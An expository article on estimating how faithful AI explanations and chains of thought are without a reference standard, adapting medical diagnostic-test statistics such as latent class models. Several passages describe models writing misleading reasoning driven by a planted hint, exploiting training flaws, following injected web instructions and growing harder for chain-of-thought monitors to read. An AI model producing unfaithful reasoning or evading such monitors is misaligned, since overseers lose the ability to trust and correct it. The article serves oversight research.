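# Estimating how faithful model explanations are when no reference standard exists

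## Why the faithfulness of an explanation cannot simply be checked

In AI research, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Some explanations rank the parts of the input by how much each contributed, often as a heat map over the words of a sentence, while others are written in prose. The most widely read kind today is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically write that the third side is 13 cm by Pythagoras's theorem and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. Developers adopted the technique because it makes models better at hard problems, and the readability of the text is a by-product.

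Many people take a model's chain of thought as a record of how the model got to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the text as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the model's output. This definition follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a developer could add a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. Its explanations would sound human, but nothing would make them reflect the model's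 computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

Barez and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and added to the prompt that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation, which included some invented arithmetic, and arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that the hint had driven the answer and the written steps had little influence on it. Someone who saw only the derivation would have taken it for a worked solution.

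Explanations can help the people who use them without being faithful, so their usefulness is not a measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that explains its outputs with heat maps, all of which are false about what the model relied on. The maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their decisions improve.

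Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. Any explanation loses something by simplifying the computation it describes, so every explanation would fail a strict enough standard. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. But the simplest statistical methods for imperfect tests need two categories, so "unfaithful" here will mean "below a stated cut-off", much as doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a stated reading.

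### Why nobody can look up the answer

A developer who holds a model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, but there is no agreed procedure for turning this record into a statement of the form "this is why it answered so". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, compares the situation to neuroscience in *An Alien Mind*, writing that researchers can find out things about small mechanisms inside a model, while "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

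Even when a network is small enough to inspect completely, the strict causal criteria that researchers in the field apply may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used these criteria to test which algorithm a trained multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, was running. With only two candidate algorithms, the paper reports perfect implementations of both in the same network, and each algorithm appeared in several different places.

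This does not prove that there is no fact of the matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They may well be right, but a quantity can be well defined while nobody has an instrument that reads it off, and an overseer needs the instrument. (There is also some dispute about which quantity to measure, since Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.)

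A panel of experts cannot supply the missing reference standard, though it might for a hard diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Labels from hired annotators would therefore reflect how plausible the explanations seem rather than how faithful they are, so they could not serve as a standard for scoring other explanations.

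The exceptions are cases where a researcher builds the model or the task so that the true cause of the answer is known in advance. These known-answer cases are valuable, but most explanations that people want to rely on come from models and tasks that were not built this way.

### Why overseers want a number

Overseers are the people who have to decide whether a model is behaving acceptably, including safety staff at a developer, outside auditors and regulators. Many of them now depend on reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic tool, a monitor, as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious interactions for blocking or review. Monitors work surprisingly often. Models that exploited a flaw in their training task, or were tricked into following instructions planted on a website, have written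 things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. First, nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to use the words already written as working memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Neither reason guarantees that *all* the relevant reasoning appears, and Korbak and colleagues note that the text could contain only the harmless part.

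The evidence that monitoring helps is fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests in 24 environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. The paper describes most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system that the company had by October 2026 for monitoring its own models, which included a model-based reviewer.

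Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect signs of this: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some design changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control over what is written in one. The researchers acknowledge that both signs are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

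Monitoring can succeed even when a chain of thought is not fully faithful, because a text that leaves out a great deal can still reveal a planned fraud. Faithfulness matters most when the monitor finds nothing. An overseer who sees nothing suspicious in a chain of thought and concludes that the model had no bad reason for what it did is assuming that the text reflects the model's real reasons. How safe that assumption is depends on how often such texts mislead, and that rate has to be estimated.

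People outside AI companies also need to know how faithful explanations are. A clinician may use an explanation to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US law requires lenders who turn down an applicant to state their principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues discuss proposals to generate those reasons automatically from the model that made the decision. A regulator might respond quite differently if 40% of the resulting notices were unfaithful than if 5% were.

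### The vocabulary of medical testing

Researchers can test for faithfulness, for example by planting a hint and seeing whether the explanation mentions it, or by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. We call a test that gives a verdict on whether an explanation is faithful a probe. Probes check whether the text can be believed, unlike monitors, which look for misconduct in it. A probe flags an explanation when its verdict is "unfaithful" and clears it otherwise. Every available probe makes mistakes, and an overseer who uses its verdicts needs to know how many.

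Doctors face much the same problem with a new blood test, and medicine has settled terms for it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical method. Investigators give a group of patients both the new test and the best test already available, then compare the results. The established test is the reference standard. If it never errs, it is a gold standard, and the comparison gives the new test's error rates without bias. The same terms can be applied to explanations.

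| Medicine | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Patient | One explanation of one output |
| Disease | Unfaithfulness |
| Test | Probe |
| Positive result | Flag |
| Negative result | Clear |
| Reference standard | Known answer, from the way the model or task was built |

The parallel is weakest in the last row. A hospital can often send a patient for a biopsy when the diagnosis is in doubt, but there is usually no comparable test of whether an ordinary explanation is faithful.

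Two numbers describe a probe's accuracy. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags an unfaithful explanation, and specificity is the probability that it clears a faithful one. A probe needs both to be high, since one that flagged every explanation would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. A third number, prevalence, is the share of explanations that are unfaithful, and it is a property of the set of explanations rather than the probe.

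In a hypothetical set of 1,000 explanations, 300 are unfaithful, so the prevalence is 30%. Three probes each test every explanation, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Each probe flags 240 of the 300 unfaithful explanations (80%) and misses 60. It clears 630 of the 700 faithful ones (90%) and wrongly flags 70.

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
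|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Cleared | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a check gives the right verdict on explanations known to be unfaithful or faithful, respectively. An overseer who has only the verdict needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which is called its predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful, here 240 out of 310, or about 77%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared explanations that are faithful, here 630 out of 690, or about 91%.

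Predictive values depend on the prevalence as well as on the probe. If the same probe is given 1,000 explanations of which only 50 are unfaithful, it flags 40 of those and 95 of the 950 faithful ones. Its positive predictive value falls to 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so most of its flags are now false alarms even though the probe has not changed. It may still be useful, since Korbak and colleagues say that a monitor with many false alarms can be worth using where a flag is easy to act on, for example by having the model try again. But the overseer has to know whether most flags are false alarms, and that requires knowing the prevalence.

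Counting flags will not supply it. In the first set the probe flagged 31% of the explanations, which looks like an excellent estimate of the true 30%, but the closeness is an accident: the 70 false alarms happen to nearly cancel the 60 misses. In the second set the same probe flagged 13.5% when the truth was 5%. In general, if the prevalence is *p*, the expected share of flags is

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

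and this equals *p* only when false alarms and misses balance exactly.

The formula also shows that one probe reveals little about how many explanations are unfaithful. The columns in the table above are filled in because the example stipulates which explanations are unfaithful. An overseer with real explanations would see only the totals on the right, 310 flagged and 690 cleared. A set with 500 unfaithful explanations and a probe with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.98 would give the same totals, since the probe would flag 300 explanations correctly and 10 wrongly. So would a set with 310 unfaithful explanations and a perfect probe. A probe that flagged 31% of explanations at random would also give these totals on average, whatever the prevalence.

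With three probes, the overseer knows which probes agreed on each explanation, as well as how many explanations each probe flagged. Probes that are usually right should tend to agree, while probes that flag at random should agree no more often than chance. The question is whether the overseer can learn each probe's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence, from the verdicts alone.

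## What medicine does when the reference test is itself imperfect

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) points out that most medical conditions have no single error-free test. Medical researchers are therefore often in the same position as an overseer who has several probes and no reference standard. The overseer could treat one probe's results as the truth and score the other probes against them, but if that probe makes mistakes, some of them will be counted as errors in the others.

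Suppose the overseer in our example scores probe A against probe B. Both have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and they err independently, meaning that A is no more likely to misjudge an explanation when B has misjudged it. Of the 300 unfaithful explanations, B flags 240, and A flags 80% of those, or 192. B also flags 70 faithful explanations, and A flags 10% of those, or 7. So both probes flag 199 explanations. By the same reasoning, both clear 12 unfaithful and 567 faithful explanations, for a total of 579.

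| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 199 | 111 | 310 |
| A clears | 111 | 579 | 690 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

If we treat B's verdicts as the truth, A's sensitivity is 199 out of 310, or 0.64, and its specificity is 579 out of 690, or 0.84. Both figures are too low. For example, A correctly clears 63 of the 70 faithful explanations that B wrongly flags, but all 63 are counted as misses. Measured against B, even a perfect probe would have a sensitivity of only 0.77 and a specificity of only 0.91.

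The size of the error also depends on prevalence. In the set where only 5% of explanations are unfaithful, most of B's flags are false alarms, and A's apparent sensitivity drops to 0.31 although neither probe has changed.

Laboratories traditionally diagnose campylobacter, a gut infection, by growing the bacteria in culture, which misses some infections but almost never gives a false positive. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (2018) analysed 623 patient samples and found that using culture as the reference made every other test look less sensitive and less specific than the study's statistical model estimated.

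An imperfect reference can also make a test look better than it is, if the two tend to make the same mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) gives a hypothetical example with a reference that detects half of all infections and has no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% against this reference if the two err independently. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

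The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, therefore says in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that manufacturers should use "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with an accepted reference standard. For any other comparison, they should call the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". By that convention, the 0.64 above is A's positive percent agreement with B.

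### Corrections that use known error rates

If the overseer knows how often a probe errs, simple algebra can remove much of the bias. The easiest quantity to correct is the prevalence. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected share of flags gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the flag rate the probe would have if every explanation were faithful. The denominator is the probe's flag rate on unfaithful explanations minus its flag rate on faithful ones. In the example, the formula gives (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21 / 0.70, or 30%, which is the true rate. In the second set, where the probe flagged 13.5%, it gives 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%, which is also correct.

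The estimate depends on accurate error rates, particularly when the condition is rare. If the overseer thought the specificity was 0.95 rather than 0.90, the estimate for the second set would be 11%, more than double the true rate. If the overseer thought it was 0.85, the estimate would be −2%.

Two further methods correct the accuracy of a new test when the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known. The Staquet correction dates from 1981. With B as the reference, it estimates A's sensitivity as

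(A's flags × B's specificity − flags by A alone) / (B's flags − total × (1 − B's specificity)).

That is (310 × 0.90 − 111) / (310 − 100) = 168 / 210 = 0.80. The formula works because 168 is 70% of the 240 unfaithful explanations that A flags and 210 is 70% of all 300 unfaithful explanations, so the 70% cancels. The 70% is B's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, as in the Rogan-Gladen formula. A matching formula for specificity gives 441 / 490, or 0.90.

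The Brenner correction, from 1996, uses the same inputs but estimates A's sensitivity at 0.54 and its specificity at 0.80, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. The formula applies B's error rates to counts that B's errors have already distorted, so it seems to add the distortion a second time.

In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues compared the Staquet and Brenner corrections on simulated data. They drew 200 samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 30%, and varied whether the reference was better than, worse than or as good as the new test. When the two tests' errors were independent, the Staquet estimates were accurate in all three situations, although the researchers recommend more than 200 patients if the new test is better. The Brenner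 correction underestimated sensitivity by more than 0.1 and overall did worse than no correction.

The choice of correction method can matter in practice. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV, where the reference was a biopsy with a reported sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.91. The cell test's sensitivity was 0.65 without correction, 0.89 with Staquet's correction and 0.50 with Brenner's. A clinic might well adopt the test if it believed the sensitivity was 0.89, but not if it believed it was 0.50.

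The Staquet correction can also fail. When prevalence is below 10% or above 90%, it sometimes gives impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 1. In a dental study, the reference examination found early decay in 92% of teeth, and earlier studies had estimated its sensitivity at about 80%. The correction gave a prevalence of 120% and lowered the estimated specificity of a laser device from 0.81 to 0.04. A test with 80% sensitivity should not be positive in 92% of cases, however common the disease is, so the error rates taken from earlier studies were probably wrong for those teeth.

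Both corrections also assume that the two tests err independently, and both did poorly in the simulations when this was false. In the running example, suppose A and B both miss 27 unfaithful explanations, where chance would give 12, and both wrongly flag 42 faithful ones, where chance would give 7. Each probe's own accuracy is unchanged. The uncorrected comparison now gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.91, almost exactly right, because the shared errors happen to offset the usual bias. Staquet's correction gives a sensitivity of 1.04 and a specificity just above 1.

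An overseer who got those figures would know that something was wrong but not what, because Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that impossible estimates can also occur when tests err independently. If the tests shared fewer errors, the estimates would be too high but still possible, and the overseer would have no sign that they were wrong.

### Building a better reference

Often nobody knows the reference's error rates. Researchers may then combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard, using a rule fixed in advance. Alonzo and Pepe (1998) set out the statistics for the rule "positive if either test is positive" in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, with chlamydia as their example. Culture almost never gives a false positive for chlamydia, but it misses some infections. A second test that also rarely gives false positives can catch some of these.

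They applied the rule to specimens from 324 patients to evaluate an antigen test called EIA. Culture was positive for 23 patients, and EIA detected 20 of those, a sensitivity of 0.87. A DNA test, PCR, then found six more infections among patients with negative cultures, and EIA had detected four of them. Against the composite of culture and PCR, EIA's sensitivity was 24 out of 29, or 0.83.

The composite must leave out the test under study, or that test would be judged partly against its own results. Alonzo and Pepe also stress that a composite is easy to interpret, because it consists of observed results and a stated rule. It can be expensive, since in principle every patient with a negative culture needs the second test. They show that researchers can instead give the second test to a random sample of the patients negative on both culture and the new test, then scale up the results to the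 whole group. In the chlamydia data, testing half of this group would have made the standard error of the sensitivity estimate 15% larger.

The either-positive rule works less well when the component tests give false positives, because the composite includes the false positives of both. In the running example, a composite of B and C catches 96% of unfaithful explanations but also flags 19% of faithful ones. A's apparent sensitivity against this composite is 0.58, which is worse than the 0.64 it got against B alone. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) conclude that this kind of composite is sure to improve on a single reference only if each component has perfect specificity and the composite errs independently of the new test. They think even chlamydia testing fails these conditions.

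Under a stricter rule, "positive only if both are positive", A's estimated sensitivity is 0.78, which is nearly right, but its estimated specificity is 0.81, which is too low. *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) describes a "dual composite" that uses the strict rule to estimate sensitivity and the either-positive rule to estimate specificity. In the example this gives 0.78 and 0.89, which are close to the true values even though the method needs no known error rates. But its accuracy depends on prevalence. In the set with 5% unfaithful explanations, its estimate of A's sensitivity falls to 0.64.

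Other composites have the same weakness. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) warns that their results may not be comparable between studies, and that adding more tests to a composite can make it less accurate. The paper traces both problems to sorting every case into one of two groups and ignoring how uncertain the sorting was.

Some diagnoses need more judgement than a fixed rule allows, so researchers ask a panel of experts to decide each case from all the available information, which can include how the patient fared later. The panel's mistakes then become errors in the reference. If its members see the new test's result, they may also lean towards it. The FDA describes a more formal role for experts, in which they write the diagnostic criteria instead of judging each case. It wants them to do this independently of the new test's results, and ideally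 before anyone collects a specimen.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges would apply to a panel that only read a model's explanations. A panel that examined experiments on the model would avoid some of this problem, but its verdicts would be based on probe results and would carry over their errors.

### Retesting only the disagreements

Discrepant resolution, also called discrepant analysis, appears to repair a bad reference with less testing. Researchers run the new test and the reference on everyone, then give a third test, the resolver, only to patients whose two results disagree. They change the reference result wherever the resolver contradicts it, and compute sensitivity and specificity from the revised table. For the chlamydia data, this meant retesting ten specimens instead of 301, and EIA's sensitivity was 0.92, higher than with culture alone or with the composite.

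Laboratories had been using discrepant analysis since at least 1984. Hadgu criticised it in the *Lancet* in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). Alonzo and Pepe explain the basic objection, which is that the choice of cases to recheck depends on the new test's own results, so those results help define the standard the test is judged against. They cite later work by Hadgu and others showing that the method overstates accuracy even if the resolver is perfect.

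The FDA illustrates this with 220 invented patients, of whom 51 have the disease. The new test detects 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. It disagrees with the reference on nine patients, and a perfect resolver test agrees with the new test on eight of those. After the reference results are revised to match the resolver, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. The revision misses six patients with the disease who tested negative on both tests, because only disagreements were rechecked.

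Revising the table can only move cases from disagreement to agreement, so the new test's score improves no matter what resolver is used. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would raise it. In the running example, a coin flip raises A's apparent accuracy from 0.64 and 0.84 to 0.82 and 0.92 on average, while a perfect resolver gives 0.84 and 0.91. The coin flip's figures are close to the truth only by luck. A resolver that always made the same mistakes as A would give A a perfect score.

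The retests can still be informative if researchers don't use them to change the original table. If the retest is always correct, it shows which of the two original tests is right more often when they disagree, but not how accurate either one is. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 study of a test for respiratory infections, took this approach to its 86 disagreements. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of them. The researchers did not reclassify any results, and they noted that this agreement did not establish which result was correct.

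### Choosing a method

The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues covers 209 articles and sorts the methods into four groups. By far the largest, with 51 statistical methods, is for studies that have a gold standard but apply it to only some of the patients. The second group corrects for a reference test with known error rates. The third uses several imperfect tests, and includes composites, panels, discrepant resolution and latent class models. Latent class models treat the true state as unobserved and estimate the accuracy of all the tests together. The fourth group is mixed and includes studies of simple agreement, which the reviewers consider useful only for exploration.

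The review's flowchart, which Umemneku Chikere reproduces, leads to the following advice:

| What is available | What to consider |
|---|---|
| A gold standard for every case | Direct comparison |
| A gold standard for some cases | Methods that adjust for the unchecked cases |
| An imperfect reference with known error rates | Correction methods |
| Several tests with unknown error rates, where a constructed standard is adequate | A composite or an expert panel |
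| Several tests with unknown error rates, where a constructed standard is not adequate | Latent class analysis or discrepant resolution |
| None of these | A different study design, such as a validation study |

The chart is a rough guide, and its fifth row seems inconsistent with the review itself. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say there that discrepant resolution is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

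An overseer of ordinary explanations has no gold standard. Known-answer cases might supply error rates for the probes, and the Rogan-Gladen and Staquet formulas could use those rates if they also held for ordinary explanations. Without such rates, the fourth or fifth row of the table would apply. A composite would be a reasonable choice if some probes almost never flagged a faithful explanation, but with a specificity of 0.90, as in the example, the either-positive rule makes the estimates worse, which leaves latent class analysis.

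## How error rates can be inferred from agreement alone

If three probes work in different ways but still tend to flag the same explanations, those explanations probably share something that all three detect. A latent class model assumes that a single hidden difference splits the explanations into two classes, faithful and unfaithful, and that this difference accounts for all of the agreement between the probes. If both assumptions are true, we can infer how accurate the probes are from how much they agree.

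The second assumption, conditional independence, is that the probes err independently within each class, as A and B did in the last section. Across the whole set, the probes are far from independent. In the running example, A flags 31% of all explanations but 64% of those that B flags, because most of B's flags fall on unfaithful explanations.

### The probability of each pattern

All three probes can flag an explanation in two ways. It may be unfaithful, with three correct flags, or faithful, with three false ones. In the running example the probability is

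0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1536 + 0.0007 = 0.1543.

Within each class the probabilities simply multiply, which is what conditional independence allows. For any number of probes and any pattern of verdicts, with *p* as the prevalence, the formula is

P(pattern) = *p* × (product over probes of sensitivity if flagged, or 1 − sensitivity if cleared) + (1 − *p*) × (product over probes of 1 − specificity if flagged, or specificity if cleared).

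*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviewed a scattered literature and showed that many of its methods were versions of this model. Newer models still extend this baseline, including those in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026).

For a set of 10,000 explanations (1,000 would give fractions), the formula predicts these counts:

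| Verdicts | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 1,536 | 7 | 1,543 |
| Two flag (each of 3 patterns) | 384 | 63 | 447 |
| One flags (each of 3 patterns) | 96 | 567 | 663 |
| None flags | 24 | 5,103 | 5,127 |

An overseer sees only the last column. The likelihood is the probability of the entire set of verdicts for a given prevalence and given error rates. It is calculated by multiplying together the formula's values for every explanation. The usual estimates are the prevalence and error rates that maximize the likelihood.

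### Counting what is known and unknown

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. A rough test is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts. Two probes produce four patterns of results, but the total is fixed, so only three counts are free to vary. That is fewer than the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each probe.

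The shortfall remains even if the overseer knows that the two probes are equally accurate. In the last section, A and B both flagged 199 of 1,000 explanations, each flagged 111 alone, and both cleared 579. All three rows below reproduce those counts to within rounding:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged by all three, if a third such probe is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.952 | 0.850 | 175 |
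| 30% | 0.800 | 0.900 | 154 |
| 40% | 0.703 | 0.952 | 139 |

Extra data from two probes would never distinguish these rows, but a third probe would, because the rows imply different numbers of items flagged by all three.

Walter and Irwig's count for one to five tests shows why three is the threshold:

| Probes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Independent counts | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

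With three probes, the seven counts are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, leaving none to check the model's assumptions. With four, there are six more counts than unknowns, so researchers can test whether the model fits, although Walter and Irwig warn that such a test may have little power. The threshold is the same in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, where Egami and Shin (2026) use three or more imperfect labels for each text in place of a gold standard, and use any beyond three to test their independence assumption.

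Even with enough equations, the error rates cannot always be recovered. If probe C flagged at random, its verdicts would be unrelated to those of A and B, and the overseer would face the two-probe problem again. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) gives the strict definition of identifiability, under which any two sets of parameter values must produce different data. Models of this kind do not meet that definition because of such special cases. In practice, a nearly useless probe causes a similar problem, since its agreement with the others is hard to distinguish from chance.

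### Solving the three-probe case by hand

Software usually finds the estimates by numerical search, and critics have complained that users cannot see how the estimates come from the data. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, addressed this complaint for three tests by deriving formulas that users can work out on a calculator.

The formulas are simplest in terms of J, the usual name for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J is 0 for a probe that flags at random and 1 for a perfect probe. In the example, each probe's J is 0.70.

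The first step is to measure how much each pair of probes agrees beyond chance. A and B both flag 19.9% of explanations. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag 0.31 × 0.31, or 9.61%. The difference is their covariance, 0.1029. Under conditional independence, this must equal

J of A × J of B × *p* × (1 − *p*),

which is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1029. The covariance is large when both probes are accurate and when the set contains a good mix of unfaithful and faithful explanations. But it cannot separate the two influences, which is why the two-probe problem has no unique answer.

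The second step uses the triple flags. The three-way moment measures how the three probes vary together, after allowing for the individual flag rates and the pairwise agreement. When all the probes have the same flag rate and pairwise agreement, it is

(share flagged by all three) − 3 × (share flagged by a pair) × (flag rate) + 2 × (flag rate)³,

or 0.1543 − 3 × 0.199 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.31³ = 0.0288. If the probes differ, the middle term becomes a sum over the three pairs, each multiplied by the other probe's flag rate, and the last term uses the product of the three flag rates. Under the model, the moment equals the product of the three J values times *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

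Dividing the three-way moment by the square root of the product of the three covariances makes every J cancel. Pepe and Janes call the result V, and it depends on prevalence alone:

V = 0.0288 / √(0.1029³) = 0.873 = (1 − 2*p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± √(0.25 − 0.21) = 0.5 ± 0.2.

The two possible values for the prevalence of unfaithful explanations are 30% and 70%. If the probes are better than chance, a positive V means that unfaithful explanations are the minority, so the prevalence is 30%. (The 2005 working paper prints a plus sign inside the square root, which would give a prevalence of 118%.)

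Dividing the covariance by *p*(1 − *p*) gives 0.1029 / 0.21 = 0.49, and the square root of that is J = 0.70. Each probe's sensitivity is its flag rate plus (1 − *p*) × J, or 0.31 + 0.49 = 0.80. Its false-flag rate is its flag rate minus *p* × J, or 0.31 − 0.21 = 0.10, so its specificity is 0.90. The calculation uses only the verdicts and recovers the values the example started with.

If the probes differ in accuracy, cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C) replaces the 0.1029 for probe A. Dividing by cov(B, C) corrects for the accuracy of B and C, which also affects how often each agrees with A.

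Pepe and Janes said they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on V. One explanation is that V is the skewness of the hidden variable, which measures how uneven the split between the two classes is. V is 0 at a prevalence of 50%, where the classes are balanced, and above 4 at a prevalence of 5%.

The formulas assume conditional independence, so they attribute all agreement beyond chance to the hidden class and would count shared errors as accuracy. The revised version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence partly from knowledge of how the tests produce their results. For probes, that means knowing why each one gives a wrong verdict.

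### How much data the method needs

The calculation above recovers the true values exactly only because it uses expected proportions, whereas real counts vary by chance. With 1,000 explanations at a prevalence of 30%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 2 percentage points for the prevalence and about 3 for each probe's sensitivity. If only 5% of the explanations were unfaithful, the standard error of each sensitivity would be about 11 points, because sensitivity depends only on the unfaithful explanations and there would be just 50 of them.

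Walter and Irwig give a real example at about that prevalence. Three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The latent class model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it. The readers' estimated false-positive rates were between 1.0% and 3.5%, with standard errors of half a percentage point or less. Their estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, but with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 points. The 95% interval for the second reader's miss rate is roughly 2% to 69%.

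Walter and Irwig also calculated rates from the majority opinion, as many people would without a statistical model. The majority method put the miss rates at 15%, 25% and 16%, lower than the model's estimates, because it treats a man as healthy whenever two of the three readers miss his condition.

An overseer would face the same imbalance if unfaithful explanations were rare. A few thousand verdicts could give precise estimates of the specificities but very uncertain estimates of the sensitivities, which matter most to someone who wants to rely on cleared explanations.

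### Two probes and two sets of explanations

Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that error rates can be estimated even when only two suitable tests exist, if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease prevalences. Each population supplies three independent counts, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities.

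The running example has two suitable sets, one with 30% unfaithful explanations and one with 5%. In the first, each probe flags 31% and the covariance is 0.1029. In the second, each flags 13.5% and the covariance is 0.0233. The flag rates differ by 0.175, and since the error rates are the same in both sets, this must equal J times the difference in prevalence. Call that difference *d*, so that J = 0.175/*d*. Putting this into the two covariance equations gives

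first prevalence × (1 − first prevalence) = 3.36*d*²

second prevalence × (1 − second prevalence) = 0.76*d*².

The two prevalences must also differ by *d*, so *d* can only be 0.25 or −0.25. The positive value gives the true prevalences, 30% and 5%, and the true J of 0.70. The negative value gives a second solution in which both probes are worse than chance.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% among 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 71.7% among 1,322 people from a state sanatorium in Missouri. Their estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the observed miss rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. The match is encouraging, but those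 patients came from the same sanatorium study and the check covers only miss rates. Hui and Walter had also suggested that assuming independent errors is reasonable when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the bases of two skin tests are hardly unrelated.

#### What can go wrong with the two-population design

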